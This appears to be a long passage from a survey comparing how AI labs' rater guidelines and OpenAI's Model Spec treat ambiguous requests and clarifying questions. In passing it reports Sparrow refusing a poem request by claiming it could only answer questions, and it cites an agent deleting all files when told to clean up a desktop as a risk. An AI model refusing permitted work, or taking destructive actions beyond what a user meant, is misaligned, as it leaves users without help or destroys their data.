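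The birthday message shows a gap in the rule on assumptions. If Sparrow mentions a childhood that the user and Sam spent together, it breaks the rule by inventing a fact about the user. If it congratulates Sam on turning 40, the invented fact is about Sam. The second half of the rule, on conclusions "supported by the dialogue", would cover this if a rater reads it as a separate requirement. Otherwise, the most likely objection would be under "be plausible", but that rule forbids only obvious falsehoods, and turning 40 is plausible. A plain message would avoid the problem, though Sparrow might not have written one. When someone asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it replied that it wasn't creative and could only answer questions.

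Sparrow's guidance differs most from the confirmed parts of OpenAI's on the currency request. "Stay on topic" allows a clarifying question, "no assumptions about user" gives at least some reason to reject the figure, and the weather example shows the agent asking for clarification. The condition "if the user is unclear" is the weak point, because a rater has to notice that something is missing. All of DeepMind's raters lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Many of them would have automatically read "50,000" as pounds and so would not have considered the user unclear.

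## The OpenAssistant crowd guidelines, 2023

LAION set up OpenAssistant to build an open-source chat assistant and to publish the kind of human feedback that companies usually keep private. Volunteers wrote messages as both the user and the assistant, and rated one another's messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. The collection has 91,829 user messages and 69,614 assistant messages. Models wrote 8,576 of the total.

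LAION's first release, *OpenAssistant Conversations Dataset (OASST1)*, covers data up to April 12, 2023. The second, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, extends to November 5, 2023, and contains 208,584 messages. LAION has since closed the project.

The website split the work into single tasks, so no volunteer had to complete a whole conversation. One volunteer might write the currency request, another might reply "From which currency?", and a third might answer as the user. LAION's *Providing an initial prompt or user reply* asked volunteers who continued a conversation to write as the same user, so the third volunteer would have to invent a currency. This is artificial, but it meant a clarifying question could prove useful in the next turn, which was impossible with GopherCite's single answers.

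### Two rules for unclear requests

LAION's guidelines gave volunteers writing the assistant's replies two rules on unclear requests. The list of things to do told them to ask for clarification "if it's unclear what the user is asking for". The list of things to avoid told them not to answer such a request when the reply "could run counter to an alternative interpretation of the prompt", and to ask the user to elaborate or rephrase instead. That ban is much stricter than Sparrow's rule, which accepted either relevant information or a clarifying question. LAION took suggestions for changes to the guidelines while the project ran, so some early replies may predate one or both rules.

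Unlike the instruction to ask, the ban gives volunteers a test to apply. A volunteer has to imagine a particular answer, think of what else the user might have meant, and check the answer against each alternative. This takes more effort than deciding whether a request feels unclear, but two volunteers are more likely to agree if they compare the same answer with the same readings.

Unlike the earlier calculation for InstructGPT's raters, the test does not depend on how likely each reading is. The ban covers any answer that "could" conflict with another reading. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia probably wants either Tbilisi or Atlanta, and even if 95% want Tbilisi, the ban rules out giving that answer alone.

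Taken literally, this would stop a volunteer from answering many ordinary questions. The ban applies only to "unclear" requests, and LAION presumably relied on that word to exclude far-fetched readings. But a volunteer has to notice that a request is unclear before the test can help, which was also the weakness of Sparrow's rule. OpenAssistant's volunteers were at least more varied than DeepMind's British raters. English and Spanish messages dominate the first release, and a volunteer in Madrid would assume a different currency from one in Mexico City, though each might not notice making an assumption.

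"Run counter to" can also be interpreted in two ways. It could mean that an answer would mislead a user who meant another reading or, more broadly, that the answer would be useless to that user. The guidelines don't specify which LAION meant.

### Applying the test to the three requests

"Convert 50,000 to dollars" is the easiest case for the ban. A bare figure for euros would badly mislead a user who meant yen, so it fails in both the narrow and the broad sense, and the volunteer has to ask. "Assuming you mean euros" followed by a figure is harder to judge. It passes in the narrow sense because it is true whatever currency the user meant and so misleads nobody, but it fails in the broad sense because it doesn't help a user who meant yen. A list of conversions from the five most common currencies would help more people, but not a user who meant any other currency.

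The guidelines also forbid supplying information that the assistant cannot access, such as the current weather, and today's exchange rate seems to belong in the same category. A volunteer following this rule might explain how to look up the rate and multiply by 50,000, without asking which currency the user meant. That explanation works for every currency, so it passes the test, but most users would find it slightly irritating.

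For "Tell me about Mercury", an article on the planet passes in the narrow sense because it contains nothing false about the metal or the god. It fails in the broad sense because it doesn't help a user who wanted the metal. The broad sense is probably closer to what LAION intended. Otherwise the ban would allow most answers on the wrong topic, and asking the user to elaborate is an obvious way to avoid them.

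A single reply with two sentences on each of the three would pass in both senses. If it ended by asking which one the user wanted to hear more about, it would also satisfy the instruction to ask. That instruction doesn't require the question to replace the answer; only the ban does, and only when the answer conflicts with another reading. The main danger is length, because someone who wanted the planet could call two-thirds of the reply superfluous. LAION told volunteers not to overload the user, and told those ranking replies to penalize superfluous details that bury the requested information and make up a large part of the message.

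*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) offers some evidence on whether people like such replies. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three people chose between seeing answers to every interpretation at once and answering a clarifying question first, then seeing only the answer that fitted. Most chose the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full set of answers in 33, with no majority in the other 8. Those who preferred the clarifying question liked its brevity and ease of use. But they were judging it together with the good answer that followed, whereas an OpenAssistant volunteer ranking "The planet, the metal or the god?" would see the question alone. The study also didn't include the option of a single guess, which is the reply a clarifying question most often competes with.

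The birthday message for Sam arguably triggers neither rule, because the request is clear. A warm, general message would suit nearly any Sam, though not one who has just lost a spouse. A volunteer who applied the word "could" literally would therefore have to ask about bereavement before writing the message, which LAION is unlikely to have intended.

### Assumptions, dodging and personal questions

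Under another rule in the same list, volunteers were not to provide "unfounded assumptions" unless the user specifically requested them, for example by writing "just guess". This is broader than Sparrow's rule, which concerned assumptions about the user. It covers an invented age for Sam as well as an invented currency. It also allows assumptions based on the conversation, so after ten messages about Tokyo a volunteer could convert from yen without asking.

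LAION also told volunteers not to dodge a question, "unless it violates a guideline". The exception helps with the conflict that Sparrow's rules left open between avoiding assumptions and addressing the query. If "it" includes answering the question, a bare dollar figure violates the ban on conflicting answers, so the volunteer may decline to give one. The exception doesn't cover the birthday message, so a reply that only asks for Sam's age, hobbies and favorite color looks more like a dodge. Together, the two rules come close to a policy of asking when an answer would conflict with another reading and answering otherwise. LAION never stated this policy, so a volunteer would have to work it out from separate bullet points.

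LAION's guidelines also limited requests for personal information to details that were relevant and could not identify the user, giving country of residence and occupation as acceptable examples. The assistant could ask which country the user lives in to find out the currency, though this would be roundabout. Asking how the user knows Sam would usually be fine too, but asking for Sam's full name and date of birth would be hard to justify for a greeting card.

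The user also had to be free to refuse, but the guidelines don't cover what happens next. If the user won't name a country or a currency, the request is as unclear as before, and the ban still applies to any figure. A sensible volunteer would probably use common sense and offer a conditional answer.

### The worked examples

Volunteers could also consult LAION's *Examples*, a page of sample conversations. Only one reply there asks the user to rephrase, and it responds to a string of random letters and numbers. No example covers a request with several sensible meanings, which the ban on conflicting answers seems to address.

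Two of the samples show how context can change what a good reply is, even when the question is clearly worded. In one, a user asks which European countries offer assisted suicide, and the assistant lists them. In the other, the user asks the same question after mentioning feeling worthless. The assistant infers a possible intention to self-harm, explains why it is worried, and asks for the user's country so that it can give the right hotline number.

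In another sample, a user writes, "I am an Ethiopian whose leg is broken" and asks how to make a cast. The reply recommends an organization that provides free medical services in Ethiopia, although the user gave only a nationality, not a location. It is reasonable to assume the user is in Ethiopia, and the reply also offers to help find a healthcare facility, but the assumption resembles the Birmingham, Alabama, mistake that broke Sparrow's rule. A volunteer who learned more from the examples than from the rules could conclude that such guesses were acceptable.

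### Instructions for the other tasks

Each of the five tasks had its own instructions:

| Task | Instruction that bears on unclear requests |
|---|---|
| Write a prompt | Make a clear request |
| Rate a prompt | Flag it if a clear request is missing |
| Write a reply | Ask for clarification; don't give an answer that could conflict with another reading |
| Rate a reply | Skip it if unsure whether it is accurate or satisfies the user |
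| Rank replies | Put accuracy and helpfulness first; no mention of clarifying questions |

Before the volunteers started, LAION had already thought of rankings that involve clarifying questions. A slide in LAION's *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, dated January 4, shows a user who is learning chess and asks for the best move. The replies to rank are a clarifying question ("What is the game state?"), a guess ("e4") and a hedge ("It depends, …"). A beginner who has just started a lesson may well mean the opening move, for which e4 is a standard choice, but e4 could be useless if a game is already under way. The slide does not give a correct order.

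LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* gave volunteers who ranked replies a somewhat fuller answer. A good reply had "first and foremost" to fulfill the request and contain no factual inaccuracies, and volunteers were to consider the other aspects of the guidelines only after that. "From which currency?" doesn't fulfill the request yet, so a volunteer following this order would probably rank a euro figure above it, and would consult the rule about unclear requests only to separate replies that were otherwise equal. Another volunteer could rank the question higher because it follows a guideline and the figure breaks one. The instruction to rank by adherence to the guidelines supports this reading too.

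The ranking rules do cover a reply that resembles a clarifying question, one that admits to not knowing the answer. LAION placed such a reply below a factually correct one and above an incorrect one. If a volunteer treats "From which currency?" as such an admission, its rank depends on whether the euro figure is correct. The arithmetic may be right, but the figure correctly answers the user only if the user meant euros, which the volunteer cannot know. The rule would therefore place the clarifying question above a plainly false answer, but not above a correct answer to what may be the wrong question.

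The instructions for rating single replies exclude difficult cases from the data. Under LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply*, volunteers were to skip any reply whose accuracy they could not determine or that might not satisfy the user's request. A conscientious volunteer would skip the reply with the euro figure, so the remaining ratings would come from people who did not notice that the prompt named no currency or did not mind.

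Under Kilcher and colleagues' published settings, each message received at most two replies and each reply appeared in three rankings, though the settings varied during the project. The researchers merged the rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs, which amounts to a majority vote when there are two replies. Suppose that one writer in ten would respond to the currency request with a question. Two independent replies would then both be answers 81% of the time, leaving the rankers no question to prefer. There would be one question and one answer 18% of the time, and two questions 1% of the time.

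Writers also had reasons not to ask clarifying questions. They earned extra points toward public leaderboards when other volunteers ranked their replies highly. A progress bar under the text box was meant to encourage longer messages, and a question as short as "From which currency?" would barely have moved it. LAION told rankers to ignore length, but writers saw the bar before their replies were ranked.

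A low rank could keep a clarifying question out of a model's training data. Kilcher and colleagues trained one model, based on the open model Falcon, only on the top-ranked conversation threads. If the euro figure ranked above the question, that model would have learned from the figure but not the question. For another Falcon model, they included the top two replies, so a question ranked second could still be used. Their reward models, by contrast, learned directly from which reply ranked higher.

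### Screening out unclear prompts

The website enforced LAION's rule against prompts without a clear request in several ways. Three volunteers reviewed each new prompt, which had to meet an acceptance threshold of 0.6. They could label it "Not Appropriate", which for prompts meant missing a clear request. Moderators reviewed messages with this label and could delete them. The system also halted a conversation if more than 25 volunteers skipped replying, which could easily happen with a confusing prompt that nobody had flagged.

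"Not appropriate" was a poor name for a label that covers unclear prompts. LAION's *Classifying an initial prompt or user reply* told volunteers to look up a label's definition if they were unsure of it, but those who took "not appropriate" to mean offensive would have had no reason to check. Kilcher and colleagues themselves group it with hate speech and sexual content as a "toxicity" label when they compare the volunteers' labels with an automatic toxicity detector. The public data include a "not appropriate" score for each message, but the score probably mixes unclear prompts with rude ones, so it can't be used to count the unclear ones.

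Of the 70,642 conversations LAION lists for the second release, 1,708 stopped because of low quality, and a moderator or the automatic rule halted 3,089. Even if all of these had begun with an unclear request, they would make up less than 7% of the total. LAION does not break the figures down by reason, and they exclude prompts that volunteers never wrote because they had read the rule.

LAION also encouraged prompts that reflect real-life situations, vary in the amount of context, and include some questions without a clear answer. This is compatible with the demand for a clear request. For example, "What should I cook tonight?" is clear but has almost no context and no single answer. The currency request might also pass, since it has a verb, an amount and a target, and looks complete to anyone who fills in a currency without thinking.

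If reviewers worked this way, the screening would have removed mainly the obviously unclear prompts, like the random letters in the worked example, and kept those with gaps that are easy to overlook. The volunteers who replied would then have overlooked many of the same gaps, so the rules on unclear requests would have had little effect, even if everyone followed them faithfully. This is a conjecture, but someone could check it against the published data.

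### No count of clarifying replies

Kilcher and colleagues do not report how many assistant replies ask for clarification or how such replies ranked, and neither do LAION's descriptions of the two releases. The data include each message's rank and scores for quality, humor, creativity and other traits, but no field marks clarifying questions. In describing the tasks, Kilcher and colleagues mention "asking for clarification" only as something the user might do.

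A researcher could count clarifying questions in the public files by finding assistant messages that contain a question and separating those like "From which currency?" from courtesies like "Is there anything else I can help with?" The researcher would then need to compare each clarifying question with the other replies to the same prompt. The comparison should include the separate file of messages that volunteers rejected or moderators deleted, which has 19,296 entries in the second release, because any short questions that volunteers dismissed as low-quality replies would be there.

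*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) reports a 2% clarification rate for people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations between humans. At that rate, OpenAssistant's first release would contain about 1,400 clarifying replies. The true number could be much higher or lower, because MultiWOZ had different tasks and instructions. A small group of very active volunteers also wrote a large share of OpenAssistant's messages, so the habits of a few people could change the total considerably.

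There is equally little evidence about how the resulting models handle unclear requests. Kilcher and colleagues observed "a high degree of consistency" between their models' outputs and the guidelines, but published no separate result for such requests. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) tested models that others had trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and two other sets of human preferences. It measured how often the models asked clarifying or follow-up questions or acknowledged what the user had said. The average rate of these behaviors fell by 7.0% after one kind of preference training and by 12.1% after another. Because the three sets were mixed, the other two could have caused the decline even if OpenAssistant's rankers had favored questions.

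## Meta's Llama 2 guidance and short preference instructions, 2023

When Meta released Llama 2 and its chat version, Llama 2-Chat, it published only a summary of the guidelines it gave its paid raters. The guidelines for OpenAssistant's volunteers are public in full, as are two short instruction sheets from 2023, one from Hugging Face and one from researchers at Stanford. Both sheets rely heavily on the rater's own preference.

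### What Meta published

Touvron and colleagues asked the raters who wrote demonstrations for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. If a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, raters were to put harmlessness before informativeness and helpfulness. They also had a list of answers likely to cause a "negative user experience". The four categories in the published summary all concern harm: crime, dangerous behavior, abuse and sexually explicit content. None covers irritating guesses or needless questions.

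Content managers then reviewed the demonstrations. They approved an answer if it was consistent with the conversation so far, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no writing errors and did not fall into any of the harmful categories. They could correct small faults themselves but rejected anything that needed major changes.

The consistency check would catch some bad guesses, such as assuming 50,000 is in euros after a conversation about Tokyo. But if "Convert 50,000 to dollars" is the first message, no earlier context contradicts an answer that assumes euros. A strict reviewer would have more reason to reject the reply "From which currency?" because it doesn't yet give the conversion the user asked for.

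For preference comparisons, Meta defined helpfulness as how well answers "fulfill users' requests and provide requested information". A clarifying question delays both until the next turn, so a rater who favored the question would need a reason outside the definition.

Touvron and colleagues do not mention clarifying questions in their account of training and testing Llama 2-Chat, or in the appendices on fine-tuning and annotation. The nearest wording is in a system prompt, text that Meta placed before the conversation when comparing Llama 2-Chat with some rival models. If a question "does not make any sense, or is not factually coherent", the model was to explain why instead of answering incorrectly. This instruction was for models, not raters, and would hardly cover the currency request, which makes sense but is incomplete.

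### Why the silence proves little

Meta's raters chose between answers "based on provided criteria", which Touvron and colleagues do not reprint. The full guidelines could have included a rule on ambiguity that the paper's short summary left out. If a reader starts with a 50% estimate that the rule existed, and thinks a summary this short would mention such a rule one time in five, finding no mention should lower that estimate only to 44%.

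Meta's summary describes its safety guidance in some detail, including the order in which a safe answer should deal with immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information, but it has only one sentence on helpfulness. This imbalance probably reflects what Meta expected outsiders to ask about, and it is a poor guide to the instructions raters received.

Meta's raters applied the guidelines to 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356. OpenAI had dropped ties, but Meta's raters had to choose one of two answers even when unsure, then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

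Raters without a firm view on clarifying questions may have used the "unsure" label often. The helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice in 80.7% of test comparisons marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", where chance is 50%. If most comparisons between a guess and a clarifying question were marked "unsure", the reward model would have learned little about which to prefer.

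### How a test can enforce an unwritten policy

Applicants for Meta's rating work took four tests. One covered grammar, reading and writing, and another had them write answers to at least six of 18 prompts. In a 42-question test on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In a 31-question test, they graded and ranked answers that members of Meta's team had already judged, and they had to match the team on more than 26 to pass.

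A test like this can select for an unwritten policy. Suppose the team members preferred quick guesses to clarifying questions out of habit, and five of the 31 test questions involved that choice. An applicant who always preferred the clarifying question could score at most 26 and would fail.

Even one such question would affect who passes. An applicant who agrees with the team 90% of the time on everything else has about an 82% chance of passing if they share the team's preference for guessing, and about 65% if they don't. The raters who passed would therefore lean toward guessing, even if neither they nor the team had ever discussed it. If the team preferred clarifying questions, raters with that preference would pass more often instead.

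Meta did not publish the test questions, so this is only a possibility. But it means that the full guidelines, if published, might not show how Meta's raters treated unclear requests.

### Raters who know what they meant

Meta's raters compared answers to prompts they had written themselves, so they knew what they had meant. In Meta's published examples of demonstrations, the same person also wrote both the prompt and the answer. To demonstrate a clarifying question, that person would have to leave something out on purpose and then pretend not to know it.

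When raters compare responses to their own prompts, their choice between a guess and a clarifying question depends on whether the guess happens to be right. Suppose a rater types "Convert 50,000 to dollars" with euros in mind, and the model offers two responses, one that converts from euros and one that asks "From which currency?" The first gives the rater the figure they wanted, so the question seems needless. If the rater had meant yen, the euro figure would be useless and the question sensible. Someone judging a stranger's prompt could not tell these cases apart, but people judging their own prompts can recognize a wrong guess.

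Web search studies provide evidence for this advantage. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, had paid assessors submit queries from their own Google histories. The assessors later compared two sets of ten results for each query, without being told which queries were theirs. In five experiments the researchers had made one set worse, for example by reordering Google's results. The people who had submitted the queries picked the better set more reliably than other assessors in all five, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

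One of those three experiments resembles the problem of missing details, because the worse set contained Google's results for the query with its third word removed. For example, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost "Mastercard". To detect the difference in quality, the researchers would have needed 43 outside assessors but only 24 who had submitted the queries themselves. Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study, by Voorhees, in which search systems compared similarly whether or not the assessors had written the queries. The search engines in these experiments could not ask clarifying questions, so the results support only the claim that people judge guesses about what they meant better than strangers do.

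Unfortunately, much of this knowledge disappears in training. The reward model sees the prompt but not what the rater had in mind, so it has to give the euro figure one score for everybody. Let p be the share of raters who meant euros, and suppose that they prefer the figure while all the others prefer the question. Without the margin, Meta's loss is then smallest when

r(figure) − r(question) = log( p / (1 − p) )

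This is positive whenever p is above one half. If 60% of raters meant euros, the reward model learns to score the figure higher, although it would mislead the other 40%. In the earlier calculation for InstructGPT, where wrong guesses went uncorrected, asking was better whenever p was below 1 − c. If c, the penalty for an extra turn, is 0.1, then for any p between 0.5 and 0.9, raters could all judge their own prompts perfectly and still train the model to guess when it should ask.

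This is because each comparison counts equally, however much was at stake. Meta's margin for stronger preferences corrects this only slightly. If raters who meant euros mark the figure "slightly better" than the question, and the rest mark the question "significantly better" than the figure, the share of raters who must mean euros before the reward model favors the figure rises from 50% to 56% or 57%, depending on which of two sets of margins Meta used.

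These calculations assume that raters write incomplete prompts. People who are paid to write prompts may be more careful than people who want something converted. Chouldechova and Mease found that the queries their assessors submitted had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google queries, perhaps because assessors had picked the corrected version of a search. Meta also asked its raters to start with relatively simple prompts and move to more complex ones, but a more complex prompt isn't necessarily less complete. Some of the prompts may also have had no real purpose. A rater who makes up a request for a birthday message to Sam may not know anyone named Sam, and so would know no better than a stranger what Sam would like.

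Meta trained the helpfulness reward model partly on comparisons in which people judged responses to prompts they had written themselves. It also used its safety data and public datasets, including one built from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Meta's raters wrote the prompts themselves, so they were well placed to answer clarifying questions, and Meta could have let them do so before they chose between responses. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that training on preferences that extend over two turns worked better than training on standard single-turn preferences. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns, so its raters had room to reply to a question, but they made each choice before seeing what a reply would lead to.

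The final human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat had a similar limit. Three raters judged each pair of answers, so most were judging someone else's prompt, and in longer conversations they rated only the last answer. Touvron and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest having raters complete a task with the model and judge the whole experience. That would be a fairer test of clarifying questions.

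### Hugging Face's instruction sheet

Hugging Face used its instruction sheet to evaluate models, not to train one. Its *Can foundation models label data like humans?* (2023) reports that raters from Scale AI compared answers from four open models, including one from OpenAssistant, on 327 prompts the raters had not written.

Lambert (2023), in the short *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters to choose the more helpful answer, "whatever answer you personally find more useful", and to think about which one they would like to get back from the chatbot. Raters marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 8, which has no midpoint. The instructions have no rule on ambiguity, but Lambert based them only partly on OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, so the omission is no evidence about OpenAI's version.

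Asking raters what they would find useful can lead them to read their own meaning into an unclear request. A rater in London who imagines typing "Convert 50,000 to dollars" will probably assume the amount is in pounds, as Sparrow's British raters might have. A clarifying question then looks unnecessary, although the rater doesn't know what the actual user wanted. Chouldechova and Mease gave their assessors nearly the same instruction, to pick the results they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query". Outsiders still did worse than the people who had submitted the queries, so raters seem to judge less well when they only imagine being the user.

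One of the two faults Lambert listed to check for was an answer that turns into a conversation between the AI and a human when the instruction did not request one. This most likely refers to a common failure of models at the time, which would answer and then keep writing both sides of an imaginary chat. "From which currency?" doesn't do that, because it leaves the human to reply. But the description includes no example, so some raters who had never seen the failure, though probably not most raters, might think that a question turns a simple instruction into an unrequested conversation.

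The other fault is a greater risk for clarifying questions. Lambert told raters to watch for an answer that does not carry out the instruction but "just says that they can do the requested action". Chatbots often put a courtesy before a question, as in "I'd be happy to convert that for you! Which currency is it in?" This reply offers to do the conversion without doing it. It should not count as a fault, because it also asks for needed information and so does more than "just" offer, but a rater in a hurry could easily mark it down.

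Hugging Face says Scale AI's raters judged truthfulness as well as helpfulness, but Lambert's sheet defines only helpfulness. The raters may therefore have had other instructions, perhaps including some on unclear prompts.

### AlpacaFarm's appeal to personal preference

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a system that uses language models to imitate human raters, and collected human ratings to check it. The instructions for the human raters suggested considering whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which answer they preferred aesthetically. Raters were to make the final decision "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". None of the worked examples involves an unclear request.

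Raters had to pass a 25-question test of their preferences. The researchers kept 16 of 34 applicants, all of whom agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time. As at Meta, whether applicants shared the researchers' habit of guessing or asking when a request was unclear could have decided who was hired. But Dubois and colleagues used only questions on which a majority of the five student authors agreed, which may have removed some of the unclear requests.

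*Diverging Preferences* (2024) identifies underspecified prompts as one reason raters disagree, because two answers can each address a different valid reading. It also finds that choices between pieces of creative writing often depend on taste. Under AlpacaFarm's instructions, neither kind of disagreement is a mistake by the rater. On average, an AlpacaFarm rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time.

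AlpacaFarm's raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time, which put short clarifying questions such as "From which currency?" at a disadvantage. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570. The instructions were also single-turn requests from an existing dataset, so nobody would have answered a clarifying question.

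### The three requests under each document

These are the likeliest winners when raters have only the published wording to go on:

| Request | Meta's summary | Hugging Face | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about Mercury" | An article on whichever Mercury the rater had in mind | An article on the Mercury that interests the rater | A long article, probably on the planet |
| "Write a birthday message for Sam" | The message nearest to what the rater pictured | The message the rater would most like to receive from a chatbot | The message that suits the rater's taste |
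| "Convert 50,000 to dollars" | A figure if it matches the rater's currency, otherwise the question | A figure in the rater's usual currency | A figure with some explanation |

If a prompt asks about Mercury without saying which one, a reply that covers the planet, the metal and the god might do best under AlpacaFarm's instructions, because it would be long and might well include a list. A Meta rater who wanted only the planet might object to the rest, because relevance was one of Meta's five requirements for demonstrations.

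One of Hugging Face's published examples closely resembles the birthday message. The prompt asks for a LinkedIn post announcing a new job, without naming the job or the company. The model Koala left blanks for both, while a human writer invented a post as marketing director at "the XYZ Company". Hugging Face printed a verdict from GPT-4, not its human raters, and GPT-4 preferred the version with blanks because the user could easily fill them in. A message for Sam could also leave a blank for an unknown age, which would avoid both guessing and asking. But a rater who thinks about which message would be nicest to get back might prefer one that is ready to send, even with an invented detail.

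AlpacaFarm's raters preferred longer answers, which might accidentally help with the currency request. They would favor "Assuming you mean euros", followed by a figure and a short explanation, over the figure alone. Sparrow's length penalty instead favored shorter answers. A Meta rater who meant euros would not need the stated assumption and might even prefer the answer without it.

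## Guidance published from 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it said that models should ideally ask clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous, but admitted that its own models usually guessed. In May 2024, it made this a rule in the first draft of its Model Spec. The Model Spec is a behavior specification, a developer's public document on how its assistant should act. OpenAI has revised it repeatedly in dated versions, so changes to the rule are easy to follow. However, it doesn't cover what other developers told their raters in the same years.

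A behavior specification describes the answers a developer wants, but raters may never see it, so it is not automatically a labeling guideline. OpenAI did intend the first draft of its Model Spec for raters. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced a plan to use it "as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers" working on RLHF.

### From "rather than guessing" to guessing openly

The 2024 rule applied when the assistant was talking to a user in real time. It told the assistant to ask for clarification "rather than guessing" if a request was "markedly unclear". Like LAION's guidelines, it penalized guessing and credited asking, but the word "markedly" set a fairly high threshold. A rater might well consider "Convert 50,000 to dollars" unclear but not markedly unclear.

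OpenAI's example sets an even lower threshold for treating a prompt as unclear. A user wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to a husband. The ideal reply suggests brainstorming and asks for good memories from the past year, while the non-ideal reply is a finished card full of general affection. This request isn't ambiguous in the way that "Tell me about Mercury" is. If a missing anecdote makes a request markedly unclear, a large share of writing requests would qualify.

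The February version (OpenAI, 2025) used neither phrase. The assistant was now to weigh the drawbacks of a wrong assumption against those of asking. It could ask, state its assumptions, answer the most likely interpretation, explain what further information would help, or combine these. By default, it should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what would improve the answer. The exceptions were when a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences, when it was completely unclear what the user wanted, or when the task was too difficult with the information available.

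In nine months, OpenAI's published default changed from asking the user to stating a guess and proceeding. The actual change may have been smaller, because the 2024 announcement gave the rule in a single sentence. OpenAI's stated reason is that trivial questions waste the user's time, and that an assumption the user can correct may serve better. The newer guidance also covers a case that earlier guidelines left open, since it accepts a reply that begins "Assuming you mean euros" as a legitimate way to handle a gap, and sometimes a better one than a question.

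The Model Spec's rule on clarifying questions has the lowest level of authority, "guideline", so context alone can override it, as when a user has already written "just give me a rough number". A passage with the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override, covers messages with no instruction, such as a pasted error message. LAION's volunteers were supposed to flag such prompts, whereas OpenAI wants the assistant to infer that the user hopes for an explanation and, if the intent is still unclear, to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can". "Robust" presumably means useful under several readings, like a reply about Mercury that covers the planet, the metal and the god.

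### What OpenAI's examples accept and reject

The February version has worked examples, each with replies labeled as compliant or as violations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 27, 2025, keeps them:

| Request | Compliant | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card to a husband | Questions about tone and memories | A finished, generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | A list for Rochester, New York, with an invitation to say if the user meant another | "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" |
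| The roster of "the giants" | A question naming three teams, or the San Francisco roster if memory shows the user is a fan | The San Francisco roster without any such context |
| Translate Python code, with only code as output | Code with a comment naming the environment it runs in | A question about the environment |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo | A request for the name of the medication | A guess that it is ibuprofen, or a flat refusal |

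The Rochester example classifies a sensible clarifying question as a mistake, which neither Sparrow's rules nor LAION's guidelines had done. The pill example treats a clarifying question as correct and ranks it above a refusal. Raters would have had to infer that ranking from several of Sparrow's rules.

It is less obvious why the assistant should guess about Rochester but not about the Giants. A user who gets the wrong roster can see which team it belongs to, just as a user who gets the wrong colleges can see the words "New York". One possible explanation is the trouble of reading a useless answer. Let c be the cost of an extra turn, as before, and w the cost of reading the wrong answer. Asking always costs c. Guessing costs c + w, but only when the guess is wrong, so with a chance p of being right it is the better choice when

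p > w / (c + w)

If a wrong guess is as bad as an unnecessary clarifying question, a model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Rochester, New York, is the larger city and has the better-known universities, so that guess probably meets the standard. There are three Giants teams in two sports, so perhaps none is more than 50% likely to be the one the user means, and a wrong guess would give the user a long roster they didn't want. OpenAI doesn't offer this reasoning, and a rater with only the examples could choose a different threshold.

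The Valentine's card example fits the rule less well. A generic draft is quick to read and easy to change, which is normally a reason to attempt one. OpenAI comments that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation", but people will disagree about how much such a draft is worth, because some users would be happy to have one to edit.

In the code example, the developer wants only valid code, probably because a program will read the output, and a clarifying question would break that program. The compliant reply instead states its assumption in a code comment.

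### When the assistant acts

All these replies are text, which the user can read before relying on it. The February version also considers an assistant that can change things. One risk it lists is that the assistant deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI (2025) kept the example in the April 2025 version. In both versions, the remedy is for the assistant to work out which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate.

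"Clean up my desktop" could mean sorting the files into folders, removing duplicates and dead shortcuts, or deleting everything. Almost anyone who made the request would tolerate sorting. Deleting everything is right only for a user who meant exactly that, so that action is sensitive to the assumption about what the user meant. LAION similarly had volunteers check an answer against the user's other possible meanings, but it treated every conflict alike, whereas OpenAI also considers how serious the mistake would be.

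The cost can change the decision a great deal. In the earlier currency calculation, where wrong guesses went uncorrected, asking was better whenever p was below 1 − c. Suppose that a wrong action also destroys something worth L times as much as a right action achieves. Acting without asking is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and asking is better whenever

p < 1 − c / (1 + L)

If c is 0.1 and there is nothing to lose, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure what the user meant. If the files are worth nine times as much as a tidy desktop, it needs to be 99% sure. If they are worth 99 times as much, it needs to be 99.9% sure, and few guesses about what someone meant by "clean up" deserve that much confidence.

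The assistant can also lower L by choosing reversible actions, and it then needs to ask less often. For example, if it moves the files into a folder called "Old desktop", a user who wanted them left alone can move them back. The mistake is easy to see and correct, and under those conditions guessing first was at least as good as asking.

The desktop example appears in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, outside the direct instructions to the model. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent must stay within a scope of autonomy shared with the user and minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. These principles have the highest level of authority, unlike the rule on clarifying questions.

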